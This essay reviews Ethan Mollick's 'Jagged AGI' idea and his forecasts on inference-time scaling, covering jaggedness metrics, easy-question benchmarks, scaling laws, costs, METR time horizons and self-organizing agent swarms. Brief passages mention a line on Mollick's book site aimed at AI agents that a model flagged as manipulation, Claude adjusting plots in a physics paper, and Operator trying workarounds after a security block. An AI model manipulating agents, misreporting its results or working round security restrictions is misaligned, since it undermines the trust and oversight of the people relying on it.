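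Mollick said he did not know whether o3 and Gemini 2.5 were AGI. He proposed calling them "Jagged AGI", meaning AI that is superhuman in enough areas to change how people work and live, but unreliable enough that it often takes human expertise to find out where it works. Cowen claims that AI has crossed a threshold, while Mollick's term does not settle whether it has. They were closer on the practical consequences. Cowen did not expect AGI to matter much to daily life in the near term, and Mollick agreed that organizations usually adopt technology slowly. He added that this might change if agents could navigate human institutions without anyone redesigning the work around them.

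### Can anyone test for Jagged AGI?

One reader asked whether the term was "intellectually honest", given that AI did not yet meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Mollick called this a very high bar and said AI was already good enough to have a serious impact over time, even if it never improved. Another reader replied that the locomotive had a serious impact too.

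That reply shows a real problem with the definition, because impact alone can't distinguish AGI from any other important invention. Mollick did say in the post that AI differs from a calculator because it can do many intellectual tasks, including ones it was not specifically trained for, but he left this out of the definition. He also gave no number for "enough areas" and no measure of "real changes". Successes like the cheese shop and failures like the riddle each support half of the definition, so only an extreme result would count against it, such as a model that is superhuman at nothing or reliable at everything.

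Jaggedness by itself is easier to measure. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed a method based on how far a model is from the human average on each task. For task *i*:

zᵢ = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

They cap each z at 3 in either direction, so that one enormous strength can't dominate. The jaggedness index J is then the standard deviation of the z-scores across all N tasks, where z̄ is their mean:

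J = √[ (1/N) × Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² ]

If J is zero, the model is equally far above or below people at everything. A uniformly bad model would also score zero, so the index means little without the average. Morris and colleagues illustrated the method with two tests, AIME 2025 for math and ARC-AGI-1 for visual reasoning.

| Model | Math (z) | Visual reasoning (z) | Average | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
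| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the two models that Mollick called Jagged AGI, ranked in about the top 3% of people in math and the bottom 16% in visual reasoning. Its successor improved at both and became less jagged because it improved most where it was weakest. With only two tests, this is only a demonstration. The two human baselines are also quite different, since people who take the AIME, the math test, are already strong at math. Compared with the general public, both models would have looked better at math and more jagged.

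Morris and colleagues also disagree with Mollick about what should count as AGI. They judge a system's level of AGI by its weakest general abilities, while Mollick's definition depends on its strongest. By their standard, a model that is brilliant at some tasks but weak at others has made little progress toward AGI, even though it may transform some industries. This is the main disagreement about what the term means, and a better index would not resolve it.

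### How uneven the models are now

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (November 2026) set out to measure that floor in *Humanity's First Exam*. The exam has 544 questions that are easy for people, in 136 groups of four close variants. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front aren't steaming. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

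The researchers tested 18 models. The best five answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the best score on this stricter measure, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra. Much of the fall would be expected even if errors were random, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The stricter score is still the one that matters to someone who wants to leave a model running unattended.

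The exam probably makes models look less reliable on easy questions than they usually are, because Kelly and colleagues started each group from a question that at least one of five earlier models had gotten wrong at least once in four attempts. Given that selection, 96% to 98% is a very good result. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. This makes sense if the model misreads the picture to begin with, because thinking longer about a wrong count of mugs doesn't correct it.

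Other tests of vision have produced far worse results. In July, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models on 85 questions covering 17 kinds of task, such as counting the separate regions in an image. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these scores are out of date, but in November *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions, also found consistent weaknesses. A model's floor depends on which easy tasks a researcher picks, since the best models are close to human reliability on one exam and GPT-5.5 was far below it on another.

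So Mollick's observation has held up, though the weak spots have changed. His example in 2025 was a riddle in plain text, while the clearest weakness in late 2026 is in looking at pictures. In his December 2025 post *The Shape of AI*, as summarized by Velikov, Mollick explained that an AI that fails at a single essential step can't automate the whole job, however good it is at the rest. The same reasoning implies that fixing that step can suddenly make a large amount of work possible.

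### From partner to director, and after

Mollick first wrote about losing part of his role in September 2024, when o1-preview built his teaching simulator and he felt "diminished" as a human partner. In his January 2025 guide, he compared reasoning models to scholars because the user asks a clear question with all the necessary context, then waits for an answer. In a later post about AI as a "wizard", he described users as receiving impressive results without being able to see how they were made.

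With Gemini 3, Mollick regained some control. He had the Antigravity agent read all his newsletter posts, put his predictions about AI on a website and search for which ones had come true. The agent showed him a plan to approve before it started and asked for help when it needed it. He spotted no hallucinations, only questionable judgment calls and misunderstandings of what he wanted. The work felt like managing a teammate, and he concluded that the human role was changing from "human who fixes AI mistakes" to "human who directs AI work". In January 2026 he titled a post "Management as AI superpower".

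That conclusion was a little early. In the same post he wrote that Gemini still needed a manager who could "guide and check it". Checking was harder than guiding. A director who only approves plans would have missed the adjusted plots that Schwartz found in Claude's physics paper.

By June 2026 Mollick had given up on co-intelligence as a description of working with AI. In *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence*, Mollick (2026) wrote that his earlier book belonged to a world of chatbots, in which people were at the center and worked with AI by prompting it back and forth. He said the first real coding agents had ended that world in late 2025, and cited Anthropic's report that AI now wrote 80% of its code and that each developer shipped eight times as much. A reader replied that the amount of code is a poor measure of productivity, which is a fair objection to the second figure. Mollick's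 new book, *Co-Existence*, came out in October. Its publisher, Penguin Random House (2026), describes it as a book about living with machines that are "sometimes smarter than us".

The "sometimes" is important. Morris and colleagues hypothesize that very jagged AI is more likely to complement human workers, who can cover its weak spots, while smoother AI may change little until it becomes cheaper than people and then replace them quickly. If they are right, this would explain why Mollick still sees "a lot of room" for people, but that room could shrink as the weak spots disappear.

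The human role varied widely from task to task when he made the book. He handed the website to Claude Code with a few instructions and a copy of the book, then suggested changes. This took minutes, while the site for his previous book had taken hours. He also made a page for AI agents that read on behalf of people, and had Codex test it on dozens of models. GPT-5.5 flagged the line "buy your human this book" as a possible attempt to manipulate the agent, so he changed it. For the text of the book, he used AI to check facts and comment on chapters, but he read every cited paper himself and wrote every draft. Even this limited help worried him, because it might have subtly redirected his thinking or settled some problems too quickly.

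He gave two reasons for writing the drafts himself. One was that long pieces written by AI are dull, which may stop being true. The other was that people would buy the book to find out what he thinks, and a better model would not change that.

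## What Mollick predicted about inference-time scaling, and what happened

A week after his review of o1-preview, Mollick explained why he expected much more from similar models. *Scaling*, his September 2024 post in One Useful Thing, describes two ways to improve an AI. A developer can use more computing power to build the model, or let the model use more each time it answers. Most of his later predictions depend on the second method.

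### Two scaling laws

According to the first scaling law, which Mollick called "really more of an observation", models improve as developers increase their size, training data and training computing power, measured in FLOPs (basic arithmetic operations). A much better model takes roughly ten times the data and computing power of the last one, and costs about ten times as much. Mollick used this pattern to sort the leading models into generations.

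| Generation | Years | Examples | Training compute (FLOPs) | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen1 | 2022 | GPT-3.5 | under 10²⁵ | $10 million or less |
| Gen2 | 2023–2024 | GPT-4 | 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | $100 million or more |
| Gen3 | 2025–2026 (expected) | GPT-5 and Grok 3 (planned) | 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ | $1 billion or more |

Mollick used BloombergGPT to show the effect of size. The financial data company Bloomberg trained it for financial work, using about 2 × 10²³ FLOPs. GPT-4 had no special training in finance, but it was trained with about 100 times the computing power and generally did better.

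The second law is that a reasoning model's answers improve the longer it "thinks". In February 2025 Mollick illustrated both laws with two graphs that OpenAI had published with o1. In both graphs, accuracy on AIME rises steadily with computing power, which is plotted on a logarithmic scale, so each equal step along the axis multiplies the amount.

Mollick misread the left-hand graph as showing that larger models are more capable. OpenAI explained that it shows o1 improving with more reinforcement learning, not with greater size. Both graphs are therefore about reasoning, and neither is evidence for the law about size.

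### What ten times the thinking buys

An invented example shows what such a graph implies. Suppose a model scores 20% on a test when it writes 1,000 thinking tokens per question, and every tenfold increase adds 20 points. With T tokens per question:

score = 20 + 20 × log₁₀(T / 1,000)

If a million tokens cost $10, the results look like this.

| Thinking tokens per question | Score | Cost per question | Extra tokens per added point |
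|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | $0.01 | |
| 10,000 | 40% | $0.10 | 450 |
| 100,000 | 60% | $1 | 4,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 80% | $10 | 45,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 100% | $100 | 450,000 |

This is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with no sign of diminishing returns. But the first 20 points cost an extra nine cents per question, and the last 20 cost an extra $90.

Another tenfold increase would give a score of 120%, which is impossible. A percentage score therefore has to level off, and it usually starts to do so before it reaches 100%. The model may have stopped improving by then, or the test may have too few hard questions to measure further improvement. A percentage score therefore can't show that the gains from thinking longer have no limit. Showing that would require a series of harder tests or a measure with no maximum.

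Real gains can be steeper than in this example. The philosopher Toby Ord found that scores commonly rise from 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores rose this way on a version of AIME, and those of several OpenAI models followed a similar curve on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. For other combinations of model and test, scores leveled off below 80%.

### What he predicted

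Between September 2024 and February 2025, Mollick made four predictions that later evidence can test:

- Answers will keep improving as models think longer. He wrote that the second law "seems to have no limit".
- AI will keep improving even if training larger models stops helping, though he thought this unlikely for at least two generations.
- Gen3 models will all be able to reason when needed.
- Agents that handle complex tasks with minimal human oversight are "likely just around the corner".

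In the sentence about "no limit", Mollick warned that a model would need to think for ever longer periods to keep improving. *The End of Search, The Beginning of Research*, his February 2025 post on Deep Research, adds that the rate of improvement slows as a model thinks longer. In the invented example, too, the gains continue but each point takes more tokens than the last.

Mollick was more careful about the AI companies' own forecasts. In January 2025, when their researchers were saying AGI was imminent, he pointed out that the companies had money to raise and stock prices to support, and might have convinced themselves of their own historical importance. But he thought the researchers were sincere, and o3's test scores may explain their confidence. It had solved 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which no earlier AI had passed 2%. Mollick did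 not endorse a date, and was more concerned that society was unprepared even for the AI it already had. In November 2026, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he defined AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. By that definition, the researchers' forecasts were more accurate than his doubts had suggested.

Mollick's prediction about Gen3 models was the easiest to check, and it was nearly right. A few days after he made it, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model until then, which was not a reasoning model, but the leading models since then have been.

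He was less successful at guessing which models belonged to Gen3. He included Claude 3.7 until Anthropic told him that training it had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOPs and cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Mollick corrected the post and said that little else had changed. But he had found Claude 3.7 cleverer for his own purposes than Grok 3, which was a Gen3 model, so a model's apparent quality was a poor guide to how much computing power was used to train it.

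### Is there a plateau?

When Mollick ranked o1-preview second only to GPT-3.5 in April 2026, he pointed to a chart of reasoning performance against inference-time compute, according to Blockchain.News. Smith's *Scaling Law Plateau Not Universal* reports that he also wrote that month that gains do not completely plateau for many reasoning tasks, and that token limits may be holding down published test scores. He made a stronger claim in May, when he cited a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and said that more tokens improve performance in hacking, math and science, with no plateau "so far". Blockchain.News' *Thinking Tokens Boost LLM Performance* (2026) summarizes the post.

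Those two words matter because a study can only rule out a plateau within the range it tested. A larger token budget also gives an agent trying to break into a computer more attempts and more information, as well as more time to reason, because the agent spends many of its tokens running commands and reading the results.

OpenAI's launch article for o1 has an early example of this. In a simulated programming olympiad, a version of o1 scored about 213 points with 50 submissions per problem and 362, enough for a gold medal, with 10,000. More attempts help most when something can pick out the good ones, and here a grader identified the correct submissions. Selection also mattered with only 50 submissions, where the score fell to 156 when OpenAI chose them at random instead of picking the most promising ones.

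Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, warned in November 2024 that the new scaling laws were empirical generalizations and would eventually stop holding, as he believed was already happening with the old one. Mollick partly agreed, writing in February 2025 that the laws were observations, not constants of the universe. Marcus gave no date, so the absence of a plateau two years later does not refute him, but it is a reason not to assume the end is near.

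Marcus also argued that the second law was much weaker than the first. He said the first had let a company predict roughly what performance a given budget would buy, while under the second it could expect only that a model would improve by some unknown amount on some kinds of problem. He pointed out that o1 did no better than GPT-4 on some tasks, and guessed that thinking longer would help most in "closed domains" such as math, where developers can generate plenty of reliable training data.

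Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl made a similar argument that December, in an essay excerpted by Willison (2024) in *Is AI progress slowing down?*. They expected inference scaling to work for problems with clear correct answers, such as coding, and to do little for writing or translation. If a model has never learned the idioms of a rare language, it can't work them out by reasoning. More training compute does help with translation, because a bigger model has learned more of the language. In an experiment Mollick cited in his own post on scaling, translators finished their work 12.3% faster for every tenfold increase in the training compute of the model they used.

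Models can now look up some of what they don't know, which weakens the translation example. Reasoning has also helped in work that is not purely mathematical, such as o1's diagnoses of emergency patients. But the general pattern is what these critics expected. In his October 20, 2026 post *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, Mollick wrote that AI had gone from terrible to superhuman at math but was still quite bad at long-form writing. Extra reasoning also does little for questions about images, and the best models do far better on well-defined physics calculations than on whole research projects.

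The critics were right that the gains would come in closed domains, but those gains were enormous. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, and in *The Organizational AI Gap* (November 2026) Mollick described how a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model proved the Riemann hypothesis. In late 2024, few readers would have taken "closed domains" to include the most famous open problems in mathematics.

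### What happened when training stalled

Mollick's claim that thinking could carry progress through a stall in training got something close to a real test. The evidence comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens it is:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Loss falls as the model assigns more probability to the token that actually comes next. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. It therefore helps separate improvements in the underlying model from improvements in reasoning.

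In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis of the figures for METR, an organization that evaluates what AI models can do, found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) explains the change by saying it is common knowledge in the field that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, until a model in about March 2026 put two years of research to use at once.

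If that is right, OpenAI's underlying models improved slowly in the period when it released o1 and o3, but AI progress as a whole did not slow down. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the best ECI score began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, and that OpenAI's models accounted for the change. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. The blogger suspects this was the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving a year later, though many people credit coding agents.

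This is the strongest evidence for any of Mollick's predictions, though it comes mainly from one company and the stall was only partial. It also doesn't fit well with his guess that o3 was a Gen3 model. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from longer thinking and how much from the training that made the thinking useful.

In 2025 Mollick and his colleagues at Wharton tested the old trick of telling a model to think step by step. With ordinary models, it usually raised the average score a little but made the answers more variable. Reasoning models gained little or nothing in accuracy and took longer. This is consistent with the second law, because a reasoning model already works in steps without being asked. It also suggests that extra text has little value unless the model has learned to use it, which the smallest copies of DeepSeek R1 had not.

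METR has proposed something similar to explain why OpenAI's loss began falling much faster in 2026 without a matching jump in ECI or METR's own index of capabilities. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note that had less review than its usual reports. If it is correct, how much a model gains from thinking longer depends on its training, and the second law has a different slope for each model.

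### The cost

Ord objects that a logarithmic scale can make a trend look healthy even when each improvement takes far more compute than the last. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, he makes this point about the graphs in OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws. They show a model's loss falling steadily as training compute rises, but both axes are logarithmic and the relationship is a power law with a very small exponent. With an exponent of 0.05, about what OpenAI found for compute, halving the loss takes roughly a million (2²⁰) times as much compute.

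He has made a similar argument about reinforcement learning. He reads OpenAI's two o1 graphs as showing that accuracy rises only about half as steeply with more reinforcement learning as with more thinking. A gain that takes 100 times as much thinking would then take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Developers could afford large increases at first because reinforcement learning was a small part of the cost of training. Once it is a large part, another tenfold increase multiplies nearly the whole cost of training by ten.

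The best reply is that the price of a given result has fallen quickly. Mollick reports that a correct answer on the science test GPQA used to cost 30 cents and now costs 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. A developer also pays for reinforcement learning once and spreads the cost over every user. Ord's estimate of the slope for reinforcement learning comes from one model on one mathematics test in 2024.

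But the fall in price comes from cheaper computing and better models, not from longer thinking, which it makes more affordable. Ord is right that relying on the second law alone would soon become unaffordable. Mollick's optimism always depended on both laws, and in practice on falling prices as well.

### "Exponential"

Mollick has used the word "exponential" to mean two things. In 2024 he called the second scaling law exponential because each further gain requires a multiple of the computing power needed for the last. Since then he has mostly meant that AI ability grows exponentially over time. A post republished by MarketNews refers to "rapid exponential improvement in AI abilities", and *The Overhang* (September 2026) opens by saying that we are still on an exponential curve.

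The second claim does not follow from the first. In the invented example, a company that multiplied its spending by ten every year would gain 20 points every year, so its score would rise in a straight line.

*Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a reply to Mollick, criticizes a graph on which test scores rise from about 12% to about 94%. It argues that a straight line would fit the scores better than an exponential curve, and that an S-shaped curve would fit better still, since no score can pass 100%. The criticism is correct for any graph of percentages.

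METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It has no ceiling. In his October post, Mollick wrote that it had doubled eight times since GPT-4, from four minutes to 17 hours in April 2026. Doubling four minutes eight times does give 1,024 minutes, or about 17 hours, and steady doubling is exponential growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how uncertainty about the human times affects the results and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves are less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3, so 17 hours could be anything from about 7 to 39.

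Mollick then noted that METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the newest models, and added that "other studies", which he did not name, suggested 17 weeks of work or more. A month later METR had harder tasks, and in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that public models reached up to 27 hours, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. Seventeen weeks at 40 hours a week is 680 hours, about 25 times as long. Those studies may have used other kinds of task or given the models more guidance, but METR's results do not support the 17-week figure.

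They support his more general claim of exponential growth, at least for software and similar work with checkable answers. They are much weaker evidence about the second law, because the models at the two ends of that trend differ in size, training, tools and thinking time, and the time horizon doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

### Agents, sooner and later than expected

"Just around the corner" is too vague to score strictly. In February 2025, five months after he wrote it, Mollick asked Operator, OpenAI's new general-purpose agent, to read his latest post, make an image for it on a Google site and download the file. It read the post and made the image, but OpenAI's security restrictions blocked the download, and the agent tried increasingly confused workarounds until it failed. He concluded that even the best reasoning models were not ready for general-purpose autonomy,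 though narrow agents like Deep Research already worked. By his own later account, the era of agents that people can simply give work to began in late 2025, more than a year after the prediction. That is longer than "just around the corner" suggests, but it was not a bad forecast.

Mollick next underestimated how well agents could organize themselves. Through late 2025 and much of 2026, he told readers that people would have to organize groups of agents much as they build a company, and that learning how to do it would take time. On October 1, 2026, in *The Dot and the Swarm*, he admitted that he had gotten "something fairly large wrong." He explained the error with the Bitter Lesson, the repeated finding in AI research that more computing power and learning beat elaborate rules designed by people. For the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI ran thousands of agents, which exchanged about 2.7 million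 messages and largely coordinated themselves. Codex started three agents on its own when Mollick asked it to brainstorm ideas for a post, and thirteen when he sketched three teams in a few sentences.

A swarm like this is also a form of inference-time scaling, but it uses the computing power to run many agents at once that pass on what they find, whereas o1-preview used one long chain of thought. Mollick's 2024 post imagined a model thinking longer and longer, like the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that needs 7.5 million years to answer a question. Thousands of agents dividing the work reached the answer in less than four days, though OpenAI still chose the problems, grouped the agents and moved more of them to Navier–Stokes when agents made progress on it.
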